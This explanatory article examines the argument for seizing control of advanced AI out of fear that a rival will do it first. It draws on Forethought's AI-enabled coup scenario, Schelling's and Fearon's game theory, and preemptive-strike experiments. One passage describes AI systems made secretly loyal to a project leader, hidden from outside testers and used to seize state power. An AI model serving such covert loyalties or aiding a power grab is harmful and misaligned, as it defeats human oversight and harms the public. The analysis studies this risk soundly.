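# Seizing control of AI for fear that a rival will do it first

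## What is the argument for seizing control of AI before a rival does?

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change who holds economic, military and political power. Some of the people who build or govern advanced AI believe that whoever controls transformative AI first could dominate everyone else. To anyone who believes this, seizing control can look like self-defence. Seizing control here means taking power over advanced AI, and through it over a state or the world, outside the rules that limit such power. States have made a similar case for attacking a neighbour before the neighbour attacks them, and much of the theory behind the argument comes from the study of war.

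Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give an invented example in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a small research organisation in Oxford. In 2030 the US government brings frontier AI development together in Project Prometheus, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. Once the project has a system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As the work nears superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), he begins to fear that Pentagon officials will weaponise his technology. An AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him, and he does. Outside testers don't detect this because the project is far ahead of anyone who could check it, and the armed forces adopt large amounts of equipment that will obey him. When the President tries to escalate a conflict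 with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The story is meant to show how several dangers combine, and Reeves's fear takes up one sentence of it. But that fear might let him see himself as the man who kept a terrible weapon out of the wrong hands, rather than as a usurper. Two details count against him. He had surrounded himself with systems that answered to him alone before he began to worry about the Pentagon, and he never resigns, goes to Congress or refuses to continue.

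### Why a few people might be enough

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Davidson on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that even a dictator cannot collect the taxes or hold all the guns himself. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

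Davidson draws his account of how coups work from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win, and a minority can prevail if everyone else believes it already has. Winning over the army does not guarantee lasting power, though. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent.

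Forethought researchers argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence on human supporters. They define an AI-enabled coup as a seizure of state power by one person or a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters, though they also include familiar kinds of coup that AI makes much easier. They have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and cyber offence, and they consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup.

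They identify three risk factors. An institution could run on AI systems that are openly loyal to its leader, leaving nobody inside to refuse an order. AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve the public. A handful of people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Each factor makes the others worse. For example, Reeves's openly loyal researchers built the secretly loyal successors, and his exclusive access kept outsiders from noticing.

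The argument for seizure also relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* reports how Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pictures what that might be like. He imagines a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He suggests that a national security adviser would have to call it the most serious threat the state faces. Someone arguing for seizure would add that it matters who governs that country.

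This kind of lead can start small. Davidson argues that the first company to automate AI research would then do that research faster, which would widen its lead. Even if several companies were nearly level beforehand, only one of them might then have the best systems for a year or so.

To extend the argument from one country to the whole world, he borrows a calculation from the researcher Carl Shulman. Britain and its empire grew from about 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900, with much of the rise due to the Industrial Revolution. The United States already produces about 25%, so a comparable relative gain would give it a large majority. (Its share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's grew as much as Britain's did, its share would be roughly three quarters.) This is one historical case, it took four centuries, and other countries industrialised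 in the meantime. But it makes world dominance conceivable, and the argument for seizure needs little more than that.

### The argument step by step

Someone in Reeves's position might never spell the reasoning out. Reconstructed, it has five premises:

1. Control of advanced AI is a prize that its holder may keep for good.
2. A rival may take it.
3. The rival's rule would be much worse than mine.
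4. If I move first, I can succeed.
5. Nothing short of seizure would stop the rival.

Therefore, if I seize control, I am acting in defence, of myself and perhaps of everyone else.

This argument differs from older arguments for taking power early because the loser's defeat could be permanent. Dictators die, and their allies desert them. Researchers at Forethought think that someone who took power with AI could replace even close allies with loyal systems, and could leave AI systems to pursue the same goals far into the future. If they are right, an opponent who lost once could not count on a later election or revolt to reverse the loss. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named the concentration of power as one of the two. Quartz summarizes Amodei's view as being that the prize is so tempting that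 nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. Both men mean these remarks as warnings, but the remarks also support the premise that the prize is worth seizing.

It is easy to believe that a rival may take control, and hard to disprove it. Researchers at Forethought suspect that many people would be opportunists about power, with no plan to seize it until they found that they could. They see this as grounds for hope, since a society that removes the opportunity would prevent most attempts. But a frightened competitor could conclude that a rival who behaves well today may still try to seize power next year, if the chance appears.

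The argument holds only if the rival's rule would be much worse than one's own. Seizing power is illegal, may fail, and may start a fight that nobody wins, so a rival who would govern only slightly worse gives no reason to attempt it. Nobody in the contest can judge this neutrally. Reeves thinks the Pentagon would misuse his systems, and Pentagon officials would surely have said the same of him if they had known what he was doing.

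The claim about moving first has two parts, that I can win and that I do better by acting now than by waiting. Students of war call the second a first-strike advantage, meaning how much better it is to strike first than to be struck or to strike at the same time. Reasons for expecting one here include the widening lead that Davidson describes and Singh's point that soldiers side with whoever seems to be winning. But somebody who could succeed just as well next year has no reason to hurry, and may learn in the meantime that the rival was harmless.

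The last premise, that nothing less than seizing control would work, makes the conclusion defensive. Ordinary self-defence has the same requirement. A person may not shoot a burglar who would have left at the sound of a barking dog. Here, courts, legislators, inspectors, publicity and negotiated limits would each have to fail. Without this premise, the other four could all be true and the right response would still be to call for help.

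The rival can make the same argument about me. If it does, my preparations to stop it from seizing control are good evidence to it that I will seize control myself. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it can lead two sides into a fight that neither wanted.

### Fear, ambition and the difficulty of telling them apart

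Several different motives can produce the same coup.

Preemption is striking because the rival is believed to be about to strike, while prevention is striking because the rival is expected to be stronger and more dangerous later, even if nothing is imminent. Newspapers use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters if the rival stands down. A preemptor who learned of this would, in principle, relax. It would change little for someone acting preventively, who worries about where the rival will be in two years, since a promise made today may not bind a rival who has grown much stronger. Reeves, as far as the story goes, is closer to prevention, because he fears what Pentagon officials will do with the technology once they have it, and no attack on his laboratory is imminent.

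People can want to control AI out of ambition, even without a rival to fear. PC Gamer's *It has a real ring of power dynamic to it* reports that, after an alleged arson attack on his home in 2026, Altman wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match human intelligence) has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". In *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring corrupts most of those who touch it, including some who want it for good purposes. If he is right, people may find it hard to separate ambition from fear even in themselves, because they can sincerely fear what others would do with AGI and also want it.

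The argument is a pretext when the person seizing power is driven by ambition and cites a threat that he does not believe in or has exaggerated. He does this because subordinates and the public will forgive defence more readily than greed. Reassuring him does nothing, since when one threat fades he cites another.

From outside, all of these look like someone gathering power while talking about danger. Statements are weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere person would make the same ones. Conduct is better evidence, and its timing is the best. The tests are whether the fear came before the opportunity, whether the person tried milder remedies, and whether he gave back any power once the danger had passed. Reeves fails the first two, and by declaring himself head of state he shows little sign of passing the third. He may still have been sincere.

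A milder version of the argument supports steps short of a coup. A leader who takes the danger of AI-enabled coups seriously might put trusted allies in charge of the AI projects, reasoning that if anyone is going to have this power, it should be their own side. The leader would call this a safeguard, but to the other side it would look like the start of a coup.

### Who the rival is

The rival can be another AI company, a faction within the same company, one's own government or a foreign state, and the fear differs in each case.

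When the rival is another company, the fear is mostly that its lead will grow until nobody can catch up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, partly because they own the data centres, have the expertise and reach tens or hundreds of millions of users. But if both companies are in the same country, either could ask the government to step in, so the premise that only seizure would work is harder to defend here than in almost any other case.

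The feared rival may also be a faction inside one's own company. Both groups work on the same systems, so there is no lead to measure, and they compete over who gives those systems their orders. Researchers at Forethought point out that a few executives might have access to capabilities that the rest of the staff lack, and might be able to hide how good those capabilities are. The fear is therefore that a faction could take control quickly and secretly, and that colleagues would find out too late. But colleagues see far more of each other than competitors do, and a company has a board whose job is to settle such disputes.

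One's own government already has the law and the army, so people fear that it will abuse power it lawfully holds, or take over the technology and abuse that. Amodei argues that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Davidson cites Venezuela and Hungary as places where elected leaders removed the checks on their own power step by step. The fear is therefore reasonable, but a claim of self-defence is legally weakest against one's own government, because the person resisting is the one who breaks the rules. Officials can also make the same argument against a company, and they have more legal tools to act on it.

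Rival states have no board or court that both must obey. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game set in 2026 in which the American team blocks all chip exports to China, and the moderator says this has raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. Both teams are racing to AGI, and neither dares think about what the other would do with it. The essay *Keep the Future Human* says that when certain military and intelligence leaders meet in private, they ask how to get the technology first rather than how to avoid its risks. A foreign rival is also useful to someone seeking power at home. Forethought expects war, or the threat of it, to weaken scrutiny of how armed forces and governments adopt AI, and a leader can present nearly any concentration of power as necessary to keep up with an enemy.

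### Racing is not seizing

Racing means trying to build advanced AI before others do. Seizing means using AI, or control over it, to take power the rules don't allow you. A company that spends enormous sums to be first is racing, and so is a government that merges its country's AI projects through legislation. A president who used the merged project to dissolve the legislature would be seizing power.

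The argument for seizing control overlaps with the argument for racing to build AGI. Racers often say that someone will get there anyway, so it had better be us, which is roughly the first three premises about a lasting prize, a threatening rival and the rival's worse rule. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, disputes the view that major actors, especially powerful nations, serve their own interests by speeding up. It argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. Someone could reject all of the paper's arguments and still be appalled at the idea of a coup.

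Someone confident of winning the AI race should find the argument for seizure weaker than most people do. The argument depends on seizure being the only way to stop the rival, which is false if they can stop the rival by getting there first and staying within the law. Seizure is more tempting when the race is close, or when the leader doesn't expect the lead to last and wants to use it before it's gone. So a statement that "we must be first" is evidence of racing but not, taken alone, of a willingness to seize anything. Many people at the companies would prefer a slower race, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that they want governments and others to impose restraint on the whole field.

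The line between winning the race and seizing control is blurry in places. Davidson passes on a suggestion from the philosopher William MacAskill that a country with a temporary lead might be the first to collect the sun's energy in space, and so end up with more than 99.99% of all economic production without infringing on any other country. It would have won more or less within the rules, but the losers might find the result no easier to live with than a conquest. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. Describing this proposal doesn't mean Altman endorses it. A firm that carried it out would have started by racing its competitors and finished by destroying their means of competing,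 in the name of safety.

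## How can two sides that both prefer restraint end up striking first?

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagined people living without any government strong enough to keep order. He thought they would attack each other for gain, for reputation and for safety, and he called the last motive diffidence, meaning distrust. He argued that the most reasonable way for a distrustful man to protect himself is "anticipation", which meant overpowering everyone he can, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to endanger him. Hobbes thought that because a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, even people who would be content with little can't survive for long by defence alone. He added that kings live like this all the time, with guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries, because nobody rules over them.

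Hobbes doesn't say how much distrust it takes to make someone strike first. Most neighbours distrust each other a little and never fight. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) tried to work out when a little distrust grows into a lot. He starts with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on, and each extra layer seems to add a reason to fire.

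Schelling was thinking of nuclear war. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) recounts that by October 1957 the US Strategic Air Command was already placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert, ready to take off on a warning that might be false. But Schelling noted that business partners who might each run off with the joint funds, and gang members who might each inform on the rest, have the same problem.

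### How much fear it takes

Suppose you and a rival must each choose, at the same moment, whether to wait or strike. There are four possible outcomes, and a letter stands for what each is worth to you.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | W | D |
| **You strike** | S | B |

If you both prefer restraint, W is the highest of the four. B is higher than D, because fighting back at once is better than sitting still through an attack. With these rankings, you both wait if each expects the other to wait, and you both strike if each expects the other to strike. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, S is higher than W, and each side does better by striking whatever the other does.

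Let p be the chance that the rival strikes. Waiting is worth (1 − p)W + pD on average, and striking is worth (1 − p)S + pB. Waiting is at least as good when

(1 − p)(W − S) ≥ p(B − D)

and solving this for p gives

p ≤ (W − S) / ((W − S) + (B − D)).

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), which reprints the paper as a chapter, gives an equivalent rule in a footnote. W − S is what you lose by striking a rival who would have left you alone, and B − D is what you lose by holding back against one who was going to strike you.

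Suppose each side values peace at 100 points, striking a peaceful rival at 80, fighting at the same time at 20, and waiting while the rival strikes at 0. Striking a peaceful rival loses 20 points compared with waiting, and waiting while the rival strikes loses 20 compared with fighting back at the same time, so a side should wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 50%. If striking a peaceful rival is instead worth 95 and fighting at the same time 40, that threshold drops to 5/45, or about 11%, even though both sides still like peace best. The first change alone would lower it to 20%, and the second alone to about 33%.

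| Case | W | S | B | D | Wait while the chance of attack is at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Only B rises | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 33% |
| Only S rises | 100 | 95 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Both rise | 100 | 95 | 40 | 0 | 11% |

Both changes make you quicker to strike, but the rise in S has the larger effect, because when a successful strike is almost as good as peace, you lose little by hitting a rival that wasn't going to strike.

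Two premises in the argument for seizing control of AI lower the threshold. Someone who is sure he would rule well will put S close to W, and someone who thinks the loser loses for good will put D very low. If D in the last row were −455 rather than 0, a 1% chance of attack would be enough to justify striking. But if striking back would do someone no good, B is no higher than D, and fear of the rival gives him no reason to strike.

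### When fear feeds on itself

The threshold calculation assumes a fixed chance of attack. Schelling asked whether that chance would grow as each side worried about the other's worry. In his opening model, each side had a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, by accident or because it secretly preferred war. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. These values put the threshold at 50%.

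Schelling found no spiral. If each man has a 20% chance of shooting for no good reason, that isn't enough to make the other shoot in self-defence. Both know this, so neither has anything to fear beyond the original 20%. But if the burglar's chance is 80%, the householder shoots in self-defence, and the burglar, who can work this out, shoots too. Schelling concluded that the result was "either joint attack or no attack", and he got the same answer when the players moved in turn.

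This reassuring result depends on strong assumptions. Each side has to know how dangerous the other is, know that the other knows, and decide by calculation. Schelling pointed out that a nervous householder behaves differently, because the more frightened he is, the more likely he is to fire without meaning to, and the burglar can see his hand shaking. Each side's probability of shooting then raises the other's. A group that decides by vote can behave in much the same way even if every member is rational. Some members will vote to strike at a lower level of danger than others, so more of them vote to strike as the danger grows, and the outcome may depend on who is absent. Such a group seems closer to a company board or a national security council than the lone householder does.

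Schelling then turned to warning systems, which can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. On a given budget, operators who act on less evidence will miss fewer attacks but start more wars by mistake. A side that becomes more afraid therefore has good reason to act on less evidence, even though this makes it more likely to attack by accident. The other side notices the increased danger and does the same, so war becomes more likely without either side deciding to attack.

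In a simplified example, each side has a 2% chance of attacking by mistake in calm times, and adds half a percentage point for every percentage point of danger it sees in the other. Each side's chance of attacking rises from 2% to 3%, then 3.5%, then 3.75%, and settles at 4%. If each side adds 0.9 of a point instead, the chances settle at 20%. If each adds a full point or more, they never settle. Schelling's condition for stability has the same form, in that the product of the two sides' responses must be less than one.

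Each side in the warning model responds to how jumpy the other is now, without thinking ahead to how the other will respond in turn. According to Wilson, Schelling took this approach from the economics he had learnt in the 1940s, when he built models of how spending and national income adjust to each other. It is questionable to assume that clever opponents don't think ahead, but Schelling also considered sides that know how the other's warning system works and can't see how the other has set it. The same resting point is an equilibrium for them too.

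Both sides would be safer if both were slower to act on warnings. Schelling found that if they are equally likely to attack on purpose, and a successful surprise is worth less than peace, they would do best to agree to have no warning systems at all. Neither could check a milder agreement, because it would concern how long each side will wait for certainty in an emergency. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, describe Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who saw five American missiles on his early-warning system in 1983. He judged that it was a false alarm, which he later said was a guess, and did not report it.

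Another of Schelling's footnotes implies that a side can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, because a rival with less to fear has less reason to strike. He compares this to two wary partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### When nobody knows what the other side wants

Rivals rarely know how dangerous the other is. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two sides that each decide whether to build new weapons, knowing their own motives but only guessing at the other's. Each has some reason not to build, which might be expense or conscience. A few people have such weak reasons that they would build whatever the rival did. The rest would prefer that nobody built, but would build if they were sure that the rival was going to.

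Fear of a few aggressors can lead everyone to arm. Suppose each side loses 100 if only its rival is armed and gains 4 if only it is armed, and that each side's private cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. The 5% of people whose cost is below 4 will arm whatever they expect the other side to do. For everyone else, arming avoids a 5% chance of losing 100, which is worth 5, and gives a 95% chance of gaining 4, which is worth 3.8. The total is 8.8, so anyone whose cost is below that also arms. That raises the share who arm to 11%, which makes arming worthwhile for anyone with a cost up to about 14.6. The share keeps rising in this way, to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally everyone. Yet all of them, even the original 5%, would prefer neither side arming to both arming, and for the other 95%, neither side arming would have been the best outcome.

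No event is needed to set this off, because each step is only a thought about what the rival must be thinking. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when costs are spread out evenly, as here, everyone arms if there are any true aggressors, however rare. Schelling's calculating players stopped at 20% because there was nobody between the madman and the sensible householder, but here there is a whole range of people, each slightly easier to frighten than the next. Forethought suspects that many people are opportunists about power, which matters because fear spreads from the true aggressors to everyone else through people who are somewhat tempted.

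The chain can also break. If 5% are aggressors and nearly everyone else has a cost between 40 and 80, the aggressors frighten only people whose cost is below 8.8, and there are hardly any of them. Restraint can also survive if one side's motives are public knowledge, because the process needs both sides to be in doubt.

Talking can help even when each side's motives stay private. This is surprising, because anyone can send a friendly message, and even aggressors want the rival to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which peaceful people send a friendly message, and so do the most aggressive, who hope to catch the other side unarmed. People in between, who mainly want to do whatever the rival does, send a hostile message. If both messages are hostile, both sides show restraint, since neither sender can be a true aggressor. If only one is hostile, both sides arm. If both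 are friendly, the peaceful people stay unarmed and risk that the other side is lying. If aggressors are rare enough, talking cuts the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing.

Friendly messages can be insincere. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's but did not mean to keep to it. Talk is also useless if both sides would rather strike a peaceful rival than have peace, because then each wants to strike no matter what the other says. Someone who believes that control of AI is the greatest prize in history may well have that preference.

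Different kinds of doubt need different remedies. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) defines mistrust as doubt about what the rival wants or how strong it is, misperception as an imperfect view of what the rival has done, and misunderstanding as doubt about how the rival has interpreted earlier events or how much it trusts you now. If Sparta doubted whether Athens wanted to dominate the Peloponnese, that would be mistrust. Taking a junior commander's rash act for Athenian policy would be misperception, and seeing a threat in a naval build-up that the Athenians thought everyone considered routine would be misunderstanding. Friendly messages can reduce mistrust, but as Baliga and Sjöström point out, they do nothing about a false alarm. Two AI companies that trusted each other's intentions could therefore still come to fear each other by misreading a leak.

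### Why more weapons don't always deter

Deterrence is meant to prevent war by making it so bad that nobody starts one. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) examines whether this still works when each side is unsure how the other sees the situation. In its model, two armed groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack. If both know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last as long as it is worth more than attacking a peaceful rival (W > S in the notation above). In that case, more weapons always help keep the peace, because they make war worse for everyone.

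Suppose each side has a slightly different estimate of what peace is worth. A side that finds peace only just worth keeping can't tell whether its rival's estimate is a little higher or lower than its own, so it has to allow for roughly an even chance of attack. For two equally armed groups, peace then requires W − S > B − D, where W is the value of lasting peace, which means the threshold must be above 50%. This condition applies even when the two estimates are almost identical. In the table above, the threshold in the starting case is exactly 50%, and the 11% case is far too low.

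Better weapons can make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose each side gets 100 if neither attacks, 80 if it attacks alone, 40 if both attack and 30 if only its rival attacks. Attacking is then the better choice only if the chance of the rival attacking is above 67%. If both sides buy better guns, the last three payoffs might fall to 70, 30 and −20. Attacking now brings a worse result than before, but the threshold falls to 37.5%, because the new guns do most harm to a side that is attacked while holding back. If weapons become so destructive that all who fight end up equally ruined, the last two payoffs converge and the threshold rises back towards 100%. Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer this as a reason why nuclear weapons may have kept the peace in the Cold War while semi-automatic rifles fuelled civil wars in Africa.

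They also find that unequal strength can be safer than equal strength, because the strong side loses little by waiting and the weak side gains little by striking first. But this works only if the weak side is still strong enough to make attacking it a bad choice. A decisive strategic advantage would remove the leader's fear of its rivals, but it would also leave them too weak to deter an attack.

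### What happens in the laboratory

In *Preemptive strike* (2013), Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi gave each member of a pair 1,500 yen and a button. Pressing it cost 100 yen, made the other person lose 1,000 yen and disabled the other person's button. Nobody could make money by pressing, and if neither pressed for 60 seconds, both kept everything. Almost half of the players pressed anyway. When only one member of the pair had a working button, 1 person in 26 pressed it. Spite can't explain much of this difference, since a spiteful person would have had at least as much reason to press when the other person couldn't press back.

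Many of the players who pressed chose reasonably. If both players press and each is equally likely to be faster, each gets 950 yen on average. On those numbers, pressing is the better bet when the chance that the other player will press is above about 18%. Nearly half the players pressed, so the chance was well above that.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a repeat with 176 students at Hokkaido University and smaller sums. Each student had 1,000 yen (about $9), pressing cost 100 yen, and being attacked cost 500 yen. With these sums, pressing paid only if the other player's chance of pressing was above 33%. Since 19.3% of the students pressed, those who didn't press did better on average. The rate was lower than in the earlier experiment, as the formula predicts, though two separate experiments don't prove much. Among men, 30% pressed, compared with 5% of women.

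The experimenters also divided the students into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The students pressed just as often against their own group as against the other, and the rates were almost the same in the 2013 experiment (29% and 32%). These groups had no history of conflict, so rival companies or states might strike first more often.

Later work on emotions is less consistent. Halevy's *Preemptive Strikes* (2017) reports that people strike more when the experimenter raises the risk of attack, in one study partly because they felt less hope. Song's *Preemptive Strikes or not* (2023) used a version for groups and found in its first experiment that a possible threat made people feel intense fear and also hope, but did not change how often they struck.

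*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes an experiment in which two players earn money over many rounds and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can't hit back. Striking brings no profit, so players who cared only about money would never do it. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear of spite. They found no pure spite, but a strong fear of it, which led up to 80% of subjects to strike. They also found that mutual trust could reduce the hostility considerably.

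Abbink and colleagues added an arms race to this game. Over twelve rounds, players could buy "rockets" (called tokens in the instructions) at one Australian dollar each, and a strike cost AU$1.50. Whoever had more rockets won. If the players had the same number, a strike deactivated both of them. Giving one player a head start of half a rocket, so that the two could never be level, raised the number of strikes dramatically. This is compatible with the idea that inequality can be safe, because whoever was behind had no way to make a strike costly, and Chassang and Padro i Miquel expect inequality to be dangerous in that case. Players struck much less often when they couldn't see how many rockets the other had, though they bought about as many. Trade between the players also made the game more peaceful. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a later experiment on fights over a coming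 shift in power, found fewer fights when the shift was smaller.

These percentages don't measure how often a government or an AI company would strike. The students in Hokkaido stood to lose 500 yen and could not gain control of a country. A leader who tries to seize power risks prison or death and may start a war, so striking a harmless rival is far worse for him than losing 100 yen. Waiting too long is also far worse for him than it was for the students, and it isn't obvious which of these two harms increases more. The Hokkaido players were also anonymous and had no lawyers, colleagues or courts to turn to, and their instructions avoided words like "attack".

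The comparison between the two-button and one-button games is more useful than any of the rates, because the games differed only in whether the other person could strike, and nearly all the aggression disappeared when they couldn't. The players had no quarrel with each other and nothing to win, so it is hard to attribute the strikes to greed or old grievances. These experiments can't show whether executives and officials, who usually have more reason to be afraid, would be less fearful than students.

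## Why does a fast shift in power tempt leaders to act early?

Schelling's householder fires because he thinks the burglar may be about to fire. Reeves's motive in the Project Prometheus story was closer to prevention than to preemption, because he feared what the Pentagon would do later.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thought this preventive motive was more common than fear of an imminent attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon also doubted that two sides who both wanted peace and only had to coordinate on it would often fail, since they could talk to each other. Talking does much less to solve what he called a commitment problem, in which a side can't credibly promise today not to use the greater power it will have tomorrow. The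 two sides may understand each other perfectly and both prefer a settlement, but still fight because the settlement won't survive the change in their strength.

In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger more than it fears an attack. He argues that Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia after Kuwait. The United States fought to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the oil supply, which would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

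Fearon also discusses 1914, when German leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because Russian military power was growing fast. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans at the expense of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise not to, but the promise would have meant little because Austria could have done little if a stronger Russia broke it. Fearon doesn't claim that Russia's growth caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he thinks worry about its growth made them more willing to gamble.

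### When a fight now beats a deal later

In a simple version of the argument, two sides divide a prize worth 1 to each. If you fight today, you win with probability q. By tomorrow, that probability drops to r. Fighting reduces your payoff by c and your rival's by k.

Fighting today is worth q − c to you. If you wait, the rival will be able to fight tomorrow and win with probability 1 − r, which is worth 1 − r − k to it. It won't settle for less than that, so the most it will leave you is r + k. You do better to attack today if

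q − c > r + k, which is the same as q − r > c + k.

In words, a side attacks now if the fall in its chance of winning is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

Suppose a fight costs each side 0.1, for a combined cost of 0.2. If your chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.2, you attack, because the fall of 0.4 is larger than the combined cost. Fighting today is worth 0.5, while tomorrow the rival would leave you at most 0.3. If your chance will fall only to 0.45, the fall is 0.15 and you wait, because the rival could leave you as much as 0.55. If a fight cost each side 0.25, you would wait even when facing the larger fall, because the combined cost would be 0.5.

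The attack in the first case leaves you with 0.5 and the rival with 0.3 on average, and destroys the remaining 0.2. You would both have been better off with a 60–40 split in your favour. But tomorrow the rival will be able to get 0.7 by fighting, so it will reopen that deal, and you both know this today. If a court could hold the rival to the deal, you would have no reason to attack.

The rule depends on some strong assumptions. Both sides know the odds, nobody can enforce a deal, and the prize is divided only once, after the shift, so the rival can't give you anything in advance. In reality a rising power can make concessions while it is still weak. Fearon's model allows for this and still produces wars when the declining side's loss of power is large compared with the damage it would suffer by fighting, partly because the stronger side concedes as little as it can. War is less likely under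 my simple rule, which assumes the rival will offer as much as its own interest permits. A rival that offered you only what you could get by fighting tomorrow would leave you 0.35 in the second case, and you would attack there too.

The faster power shifts, the more the rising side has to concede in advance to keep the peace. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, between one round of bargaining and the next, than peace would save. The rising side can offset a slow shift with concessions along the way, but if the shift is sudden, even conceding everything it has today may not be enough, and it can't credibly promise to concede the rest later.

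Powell finds the same mechanism in coups and civil wars, where a temporarily strong faction uses its strength to secure lasting gains. He also finds it in the preemptive attacks described in the previous section. When striking first is a big advantage, a side that chooses to talk gives the other the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Some concessions also shift power, because the thing conceded is a source of strength. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, and Fearon thinks a main reason was that the Finns expected him to use them to press for more.

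Learning more about a rival won't necessarily make war less likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

### What a promise about AI would be worth

Several writers have applied this argument to AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They find this difficult because penalties that would restrain a country today might not restrain it once it was vastly richer and stronger. Its intentions could also change, because new people take office or because the same people want more once they can get it.

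Both difficulties apply to company executives as well as to countries. An executive who sincerely promises to share power can't be sure of keeping that promise after five years of commanding superintelligent systems, and can't bind a successor to it.

In some formal models, AI also makes restraint harder. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the RAND research institute, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest, both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each ends up sabotaging the other. The contest becomes less stable when Root adds "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike, though adding shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, can make cooperation possible again. The results depend on the payoffs Root chose, so they show what could follow from certain beliefs,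 not how likely anyone is to hold them.

### How fast the gap could open

The argument depends on a large and rapid shift in power, so it matters how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measure a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes about half the time. In November 2026 they estimated that time horizons on their mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

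If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a lab six months behind the leader has a time horizon about a third as long, since 2 to the power of 6/3.6 is about 3.2. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, so a lab six months behind them would be at around eight and a half hours, or roughly one working day instead of three.

But if both labs keep doubling every 3.6 months, the leader stays about three times ahead, so power doesn't shift and neither lab has a new reason to attack. The danger begins when the lead grows. If the leader's doubling time fell to two months while the follower's stayed the same, the gap would grow from about threefold to eightfold in another six months. Davidson worries that the first lab to automate AI research will pull away in this way.

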